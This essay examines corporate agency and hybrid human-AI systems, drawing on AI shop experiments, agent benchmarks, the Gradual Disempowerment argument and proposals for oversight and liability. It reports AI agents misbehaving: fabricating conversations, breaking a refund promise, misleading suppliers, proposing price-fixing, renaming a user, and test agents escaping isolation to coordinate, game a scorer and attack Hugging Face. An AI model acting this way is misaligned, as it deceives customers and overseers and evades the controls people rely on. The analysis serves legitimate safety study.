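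Watson (2021) thinks, in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, that replacing directors with software would be less radical than it sounds. The corporation has been legally separate from human beings for centuries. She argues that the English East India Company also became separate in function in the seventeenth century, because its board had to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. If directors already have to pursue a fixed purpose on behalf of an artificial person, it may not matter much whether they are human.

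Her history explains why the law could easily accommodate the change. But even as a separate legal entity, the East India Company needed clerks, sailors and soldiers, any of whom could desert or disobey. Software that replaced such people would remove this dependence, which three centuries of company law had not changed.

### A shop run by Claude

Experiments can test whether software can do the people's part. In one called Project Vend, Anthropic let one of its Claude AI models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices, searched for suppliers and dealt with customers by chat.

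Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous goods, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

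On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon employee and replied irritably when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It eventually described the episode as an April Fools' joke.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and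 thought Seymour had helped little.

A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did worse, losing more than $1,000. Reporters talked it into giving away a games console, and one presented forged board documents suspending the chief executive's powers, which the agents accepted. People in a company usually use signatures, familiar faces and a sense of what is plausible to help judge who has authority, but the agents had only a chat channel in which anyone could claim it.

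In both phases, Andon's employees did the physical work of buying and delivering goods and filling the shelves, and Anthropic supplied the money, the premises and the customers. People also decided what the business was for, and they redesigned it after the first attempt lost money, a second chance that a shop going broke in the ordinary economy would not have had.

### A simulated year and a simulated office

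Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built a simulation called Vending-Bench to see how models behave over longer periods. In the first version, from February 2025, a model started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It ordered stock by email, set prices and told a simulated assistant to fill the machine. The run ended if the model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

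Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. In one failed run, the model decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not generally coincide with the model running out of memory for earlier messages, so forgetting alone cannot explain them.

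The second version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

Claude Opus 4.6 made striking profits, but it also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, misled suppliers about its other offers, and proposed fixing prices when it competed against other models. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the exercise as a game. Still, the instruction relied on unwritten limits that an employee might have brought to the job, such as worry about being caught or a belief that the refund was owed.

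TheAgentCompany, by Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tests office work instead of management. Its 175 tasks are set at an imaginary software company and include writing code, screening job applicants and preparing accounts. The models use the company's internal websites and can message colleagues played by other AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24 per cent of the tasks in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed 30 per cent by the following May. One model couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

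People spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks, providing everything needed to do them and defining success. A high score would therefore show that software can do a job someone has already specified, which is most of an employee's work but little of a board's. The scores are also old. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites a recent project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

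### The check that labour provides

If software keeps improving, companies may need far fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as a result, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that these institutions serve people tolerably well. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly without intending to, because institutions need human work. In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

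If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Workers also lose the power to refuse to work, which OpenAI's employees used against their board in 2023. A harmful business that struggles to recruit decent staff today could rent as much competent AI labour as it wanted. Governments face similar incentives, because a state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' cooperation.

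Kulveit and colleagues think that competition will push firms to replace people with software, whatever their managers prefer. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower than one that does not. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others, but AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work.

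The effects could also reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could influence legislation and public opinion in favour of further automation, which would make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The pump company's program might work exactly as intended while the company had less and less reason to serve people.

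### Do ownership, votes and laws remain?

One objection is that people would still own the companies. If the pump company replaced its whole staff with software, its profits would go to its shareholders, who could spend the money on coffee or anything else. The shareholders could also vote out the board.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable. In their milder scenario, people grow richer through stock or government payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Ownership is also a poor substitute for wages if most people own little. Shareholders can control a company only if they understand what it is doing, which would be difficult if software made thousands of decisions an hour.

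Shareholders may be able to keep some control over a company even if they don't understand the software that runs it. They have never understood most of what a large company does, and they still replace directors when results disappoint them. A rule requiring human directors would help preserve this power, provided that the directors could switch the software off without ruining the business.

Votes and laws might survive too. A democracy could tax AI companies heavily and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that had much less need for their work. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial comparison, because their governments also need relatively little from taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods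 and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country already has when the money arrives may matter as much as the source of the money.

Another objection is that labour may never have been such a strong check. Caterpillar probably came out ahead in its dispute with its workers, and slave economies ran on forced labour for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions have sometimes produced abhorrent results while relying on people, but they claim that this reliance set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The limit may have allowed a lot of harm, but none of the objections shows that removing it would be safe.

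The speed of the process is harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues assume that firms that resist automation will lose to firms that adopt it. Yet the supermarket chains' uniform prices and the car dealers' poor choices of contract survived competition for years. If firms can also resist automation for years before losing to competitors, people may have longer to respond than the argument implies.

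### A company made only of software

List's conditions for agency do not require an agent to be made of any particular material, so a company made up only of AI agents could in principle meet them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats corporations and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon, and such a company would be both a corporation and an AI system.

If three AI agents replaced the pump company's directors and held the same opinions about the guard as the directors did, their majority judgments would be just as inconsistent, because List and Pettit's theorem applies to judgments regardless of who makes them. Copies of one model might disagree less often than three people do, but they might also share the same errors, in which case a vote among them would add little.

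Software would change the company a good deal in other respects. A human fitter takes years to raise and train, while a program can be copied in minutes. Genewein and colleagues, who discuss fully automated corporations as possible group agents, estimate that the cost of computing a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The company would still depend on chips, electricity and the people who maintain them, but much less on whether any particular person is willing to take a job.

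Copying makes it hard to tell how many agents there are, a problem that human companies do not have. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in several other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to make the connection. Punishing the assistant would deter nothing if a different agent with different goals was responsible.

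Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. Its acts would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate, which an AI manager could share with subordinate agents for limited purposes. A court could then trace every act to a company and its owners. The reporters' forged board papers, for example, would have had no effect without the certificate.

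Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop into coherent agents. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are, and the A-corp holds both. The manager therefore has a strong reason to give authority only to agents that share its goals, and to check on them. A-corps that do this badly will waste their resources and fail. Those that survive will have reasonably stable goals, and the threat of paying damages will influence them even if none of their agents cares about the law.

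This is a prediction about where things would settle in the long run, and no A-corps exist to test it on. Selection may be slow. The argument also depends on AI managers being able to tell which other agents share their goals, and human boards have never fully solved that problem with their own staff. If the argument holds, the result would be a group agent in List's sense with no human members, though humans would own it.

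### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, many AI agents organised themselves without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test several models on hacking tasks, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two AI safety organisations, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

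Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They wanted to fool the automated system that scored their work, and the attack grew out of their attempts to learn how it operated. They developed conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job. One agent became a leading coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to that agent.

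Some agents also ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the group. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes one agent that promised to take such a risk and then tried to delay. When another agent reminded it of its promise, it agreed to go ahead.

Grinbaum uses "the Board" for the social order that grew up on the message board. He argues that it was more than a collection of individuals. Nobody designed it, its projects outlasted particular agents, and it contained different roles. Its members treated its demands as reasons to act, although some disobeyed. He calls this "self-transcendence": the agents together created an order that then constrained them as if it had come from outside.

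But he does not claim that the Board met all the criteria for corporate agency. Its membership kept changing and its boundaries were unclear. It had no single procedure for reaching decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. The most prominent coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, so the Board did not simply carry out one agent's plan either.

The agents generally thought the scoring system would read their work records to check how they had obtained an answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. The error spread because new agents accepted earlier agents' conclusions, much as Luhmann's organisations build on decisions that nobody re-examines. An observer who knew about this mistake could have predicted a lot of what the agents did. Yet each agent could hold the belief itself, so there was little need to attribute it to the Board as a whole.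 The pump company's judgment about its guard is different, because a procedure produces it and no director shares it.

Something similar is true of the Board's goals. Most of the agents wanted the same thing from the start, so their cooperation looks more like a strike than a trade union. The agents that put their own tasks at risk don't fit this comparison as well, because they seem to have adopted a goal from the group. An organisation that could reliably get its members to adopt its goals, and that had a settled way of deciding what to ask of them, would have a much better claim to be an agent.

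The Board also did little to keep itself going. It could recruit only from the agents that OpenAI had started, and it grew when OpenAI started more of them on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine. The Board could not start a new agent when one stopped, whereas the pump company can advertise for a new fitter when the old one leaves.

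These conclusions rest on incomplete evidence. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also missed a small part of the communication. Grinbaum adds that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what caused its behaviour.

He is also wary of how people tell the story. Within days, journalists were writing about a swarm, a hive mind and a quasi-government, as if the agents had at some moment become a single entity. Treating them as one protagonist makes 70,000 messages easier to understand, but it also lets readers blame that protagonist instead of the people who designed and supervised the tests. Unlike a company, the Board had no assets and no legal existence, so anyone seeking compensation would have to seek it from OpenAI.

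## What do corporations teach about designing hybrid systems?

In a hybrid system, people supply some components of agency and software supplies others. The pump company became one when its board began to rely on a forecasting program. Designers of such systems have to decide which work to give to software and how to connect the components. Companies have faced a similar problem for centuries, because they make one agent out of components in different offices.

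### Four components

An effective agent needs goals, an understanding of the circumstances that matter to those goals (situational awareness), the ability to work out which of its available actions would serve them (planning capacity), and the ability to carry out its plan (implementation capacity). List's three conditions cover the same requirements, but planning is not a separate condition.

In a person, these components are hard to separate. A cook who tastes a soup and reaches for the salt does not consult separate parts of herself about the taste and about what to do. In a company, the sales staff may know what customers want, the board may set the goals, an engineer may draw up the plan and factory workers may carry it out.

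Scaffolding means the connections between the components, which determine what information passes through and in what form. At the pump company, it includes order forms, monthly reports and board meetings. Builders of AI agents use the word more narrowly, for the software around a language model that manages its memory, runs its tools and limits what it can do. Boer and Sileno, in the 2026 version of *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, also call this software a harness. They argue that it functions as an institution because it determines what each part of the system can know and do, and who can challenge the result.

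A system with good components can still fail if the scaffolding that connects them is bad. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after sailing with its bow doors open. The crew could have seen that the doors were open and the captain could have delayed sailing, but there was no signal to alert him.

### Four ways to divide an agent

Two parties can share out the components in many ways, and four of them are already familiar:

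| Arrangement | What one party keeps | What the other supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, implementation | Planning | A manager describes a staffing problem to a coach or a chatbot, then acts on the advice |
| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation | Awareness, planning | A patient takes the treatment that a doctor prescribes after tests |
| Agentic tool | Goals, broad awareness, main plan | Implementation, with some local awareness and planning | A designer builds a website to a client's brief |
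| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | An executor carries out a dead person's will |

A listed company can be seen as a passive actor with its board as a planning oracle. The legal entity has a built-in goal of serving its shareholders. The board uses information from employees or outside advisers to work out how to achieve this, and the company then takes the formal step, such as appointing a chief executive.

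This fits the appointment of a chief executive fairly well, but it makes the goal seem more definite than it is. Directors have wide freedom to decide what serves the shareholders, so in practice the board supplies much of the goal as well as the plan. The legal entity also cannot carry out anything by itself, since somebody has to sign the new chief executive's contract. In these respects the board is more like the executor of a will. The main difference is that shareholders can replace their directors.

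### Buying castings

Suppose the pump company uses software to help buy its castings:

| Component | Who supplies it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The board | A written policy to keep six weeks' stock at the lowest total cost, including the cost of failures |
| Situational awareness | Warehouse and testing staff | Stock levels, delivery dates and failure rates |
| Planning | A program from an outside developer | A recommended order and its estimated cost |
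| Implementation | The purchasing manager and the accountant | A signed order and a payment |

Now suppose that the developer secretly earns a commission from one foundry and has built the program to favour it. This foundry charges $100 a casting, and 5 per cent of its castings fail, each at a cost to the company of $400. A rival charges $110, but only 1 per cent of its castings fail. The average cost of a casting is therefore

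100 + 0.05 × 400 = $120 from the favoured foundry, and

110 + 0.01 × 400 = $114 from the rival.

The program reports a failure rate of 2 per cent for the favoured foundry, which makes its castings appear to cost $108. The purchasing manager checks the prices, the arithmetic and the budget, finds nothing wrong and signs. If the company buys 10,000 castings a year, the decision costs it $60,000.

Requiring her approval would stop an obviously bad order, but not one that looks good because the program supplied a false figure. If the testing staff send their failure counts straight to her, she can see that the true rate is 5 per cent. The company is therefore safer using the program as a planning advisor than as a planning oracle, because an oracle also supplies the information she would need to check its plan.

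A program can do the same damage without serving anyone else's interests. If the board's policy mentioned only price, a program that followed it correctly would choose the same foundry.

Boer and Sileno explain the separation of powers in government in a similar way. If one body both gives orders and interprets what has happened, it can interpret events to suit its orders instead of following the rules. By this reasoning, the program that chooses the foundry should not also decide whether a delivery was acceptable.

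They also point out that engineers mostly judge a system by its average performance, whereas a legal system is organised around cases where someone complains. If the pump company's software wrongly rejects a delivery, the foundry needs a way to reach a person who can reverse the decision.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures such as voting systems. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, also argued that corporations are artificial agents. He saw little risk of robots taking over the world, but thought few people recognised the artificial agents they already lived with.

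The comparison helps us think about how an agent's goals change under pressure. Suppose the pump company's charter committed it to bringing clean water to poor villages, while its bank and investors rewarded it for profit. The board might openly abandon the mission, or keep the wording but stretch its meaning, for example by counting a holiday resort as a village. Managers might persuade themselves that growth was the best way to help villages in the long run. Even if nobody's beliefs changed, staff might learn that questions about the mission annoyed their superiors, and the company might hire so many salesmen and lawyers that hardly anyone's job involved villages.

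Training could put an AI system under similar pressure if its developers gave it written principles but rewarded it mainly for finishing tasks. It might then follow the principles only where a breach would be obvious. This is different from balancing two goals. A company that balanced profit against disaster relief would give something every year, while one that cared only about local disasters would give nothing until its own town flooded. A test of only obvious cases would not distinguish an AI system with firm principles from one that applied them only when a breach was obvious.

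The comparison is weaker for the role of people. List notes that people often constitute a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and putting it into operation. A company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes and behaviour, but an AI system's do not supervene on its designers'. He compares designers to parents, who help make their children what they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

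This affects how people can control each kind of system. If the pump company's directors all change their minds about the safety guard and vote again, the company has changed its mind, but a program whose developers all regret how they trained it carries on as before until someone retrains it or switches it off. A hybrid system involves both relations. When the company orders castings, the purchasing manager's signature is part of that act, while the developer's work only helped to cause it.

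Corporations also differ from programs in how they can be copied. Kuipers observed that corporations are much easier to create, split and merge than people, which makes it harder to assign responsibility to them, but he thought that most of a corporation's knowledge was in its members' minds and skills. Founding a second pump company therefore does not produce a second trained workforce, whereas copying a program reproduces its skills along with its errors.

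Agents that are alike may also find it easier to cooperate against outsiders. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which AI sellers set prices. Three patient language-model agents raised prices by 36 per cent. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised them by only 10 per cent, and one paired with a simpler learning algorithm raised them by 2 to 8 per cent. The number of agents also mattered, as five patient agents raised prices by only 3 per cent. Some differences did not prevent collusion: two patient models of different sizes still raised prices by 21 per cent.

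Software is also faster. A major decision in a company usually takes days or weeks of meetings and messages, which gives people time to object. A group of AI agents could make such a decision and act on it before any person had read the agents' first message.

Finally, developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal does little to hinder a company if another model will do the work immediately.

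### Do people and AI do better together?

In most hybrid systems that researchers have tested, software advises and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary, to make different tasks comparable.

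On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, people used the same interface for different tasks. The AI identified birds correctly 73 per cent of the time and people did so 81 per cent of the time, but together they reached 90 per cent. The AI also scored 73 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people scored only 55 per cent, and together they scored 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can judge when to trust the AI.

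Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

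The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments varied widely. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. But the pattern makes sense, since a person who only approves or rejects the software's answer adds little if she is worse at the task than the software.

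If accuracy on routine orders were all that mattered, the pump company might do better to remove a purchasing manager who was less accurate than its software. But these experiments measure average performance on tasks set by researchers. They do not show whether she would notice that the software was serving a foundry's interests, or stop it.

A team's performance also depends on how its members coordinate. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions with teams of AI agents and simulated people. Adding members could make a team perform worse if it had no structure for coordination. Teams performed better when they had a shared memory and a particular member had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. Real people might behave differently from the simulated ones.

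Field experiments have also produced mixed findings. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one at Procter & Gamble in which teams working with AI performed best, but it cites other research showing that AI often reduces communication and trust within teams. The match between person and software may matter too. Ju (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, paired 1,258 people with AI agents instructed to display different personalities. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and some combinations of personalities worked better than others.

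### Organisations made of AI agents

Adding more AI agents does not reliably help either. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, testing 260 configurations on six sets of tasks with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

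Coordination has drawbacks, because agents have to compress what they know into messages and use part of their budget to read other agents' messages. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding others tended to reduce performance. Mistakes can also spread. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams of agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites other studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew.

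An organisation of AI agents can also be more effective than a single agent while behaving less ethically. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different jobs. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal in a situation based on a real case of alleged corporate wrongdoing. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommendation system or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Business goals conflicted with ethics in these tasks. In the news task, for example, false stories attracted more views than true ones.

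Organisations built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 achieved better business results than single agents but scored lower on ethics. For proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a seven-point scale, the single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap came from refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, but excluding them still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical.

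The agents' messages suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not help much. In one run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

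OpenAI's employees could defeat their board because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. A single agent that refuses lacks that power if the others can work around it.

Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. All the models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The results still give designers a reason to test an organisation as a whole, since it may behave badly even if each agent behaves well when tested alone.

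### Planning without goals

One proposal for making hybrid systems safer is to use software that plans but has no goals of its own. People can also plan for goals they do not have. A householder can work out how a burglar would get into her house, and consultants make plans for clients whose aims they do not share. If a program only made plans, designers could test it separately from the parts of the system that set goals and carry out actions.

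It may be hard to build a powerful general planner that does not acquire aims during training, and a developer could also build aims into it, as in the castings example. Some biases would do less harm. For example, an adviser who never suggests breaking the law offers fewer plans, but this does not make her seek power over her client.

A planner with no goals becomes part of a system that has goals once someone connects it to a written goal and a bank account. Many AI agents already work roughly this way. Software gives a language model a goal and carries out the actions the model chooses. The safety of such a system therefore depends on the software around the planner as well as the planner itself.

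If a system depends on a person to carry out its plan, that dependence is a real check as long as she has her own information, can get a plan elsewhere, and can tolerate the consequences of doing nothing. The check is a formality if the program decides what she sees, or if she has relied on it for so long that she can no longer plan without it.

### Keeping people at the decisions that matter

Kuipers argued that a corporation has no conscience, because it cannot feel shame or guilt. He argued that it also has no imagination of its own but can use its members' imagination, as Apple used Steve Jobs's. He suggested that a corporation might use its members' moral sense in the same way, instead of putting profit above it. He also imagined a financial firm with no human workers or even shareholders, which would have no human moral sense to use.

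This supports keeping people in hybrid systems, but they need to see enough of a decision to judge it. A purchasing manager who sees only a price and a quantity is in much the same position as the agents who made financial projections in Shen and colleagues' consultancy.

She also needs time. If she approves 200 orders in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If software increases the number to 2,000, she has about 14 seconds. She could instead pick 20 orders at random and spend 24 minutes on each. Suppose 1 per cent of orders are bad and she recognises every bad one she examines. Her chance of finding at least one is about 18 per cent in a day (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 98 per cent in twenty working days (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰).

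Random checks would probably expose a program that regularly favoured one foundry, but would probably miss a single disastrous order. So the company could also require her approval for every order above a certain value. Or it could divide the work, so that the program calculates quantities and she decides which foundries the company deals with.

Her approval is a formality if she cannot realistically withhold it. She may lack the authority to refuse, or refusing may force the factory to stop because nobody remembers how to order castings without the program. The pump company's directors had the authority to reject their software's recommendations, but by the second year they had stopped doing so. A company can test whether its staff still catch errors by occasionally slipping in a bad order, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

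### Moral agency or someone to pay

List proposes that regulators allow an autonomous AI system in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, transport and war, only if it is fit to bear responsibility for its actions or legal representatives take on that responsibility in full. To be fit, it must be able to judge right from wrong and act on its judgments, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. He proposes a similar rule for powerful corporations, which can meet it partly through ethics committees and compliance departments.

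Developers could try to give an AI system moral judgment by programming rules into it or training it on examples of good decisions. List thinks rules would be easier to check but very hard to write, while training might capture human morality better but would be harder to check. He also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would let investigators reconstruct a system's decisions after an accident.

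Shen and colleagues' results are a problem for this part of the proposal, because an organisation might fail a test of moral judgment even if every agent in it passed. Regulators would need to test the whole system, including the people in it.

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another in particular social settings, rather than something an AI system has, and that it is tied to accountability. Companies can shift the blame for harm onto their software if they convince the public that their models are agents.

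List shares the worry about blame, and says that nobody should escape responsibility because "the algorithm did it". Where a system is not a responsible agent, he suggests strict liability, under which its owner or operator pays for any harm it does, even without being at fault. An owner can still be liable if the software is treated as an agent, just as the pump company has to pay for the injury when its fitter drops a spanner on a customer, even though the fitter is an agent.

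Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a company's AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and the company could remove the danger for $50,000 a year. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the company has only $1 million to lose, its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million could correct this if the insurer charged about $100,000 a year for the risk and much less once the company had removed it.

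Making a person responsible has similar limits. List quotes Robert Sparrow's argument that it would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for an autonomous weapon whose actions he could not control. Holding him responsible would also do little to make the weapon safer. If the responsible person can't inspect the system and stop it, the company has only decided in advance whom to blame. She is a real check if she can do both and has something to lose if she fails to.
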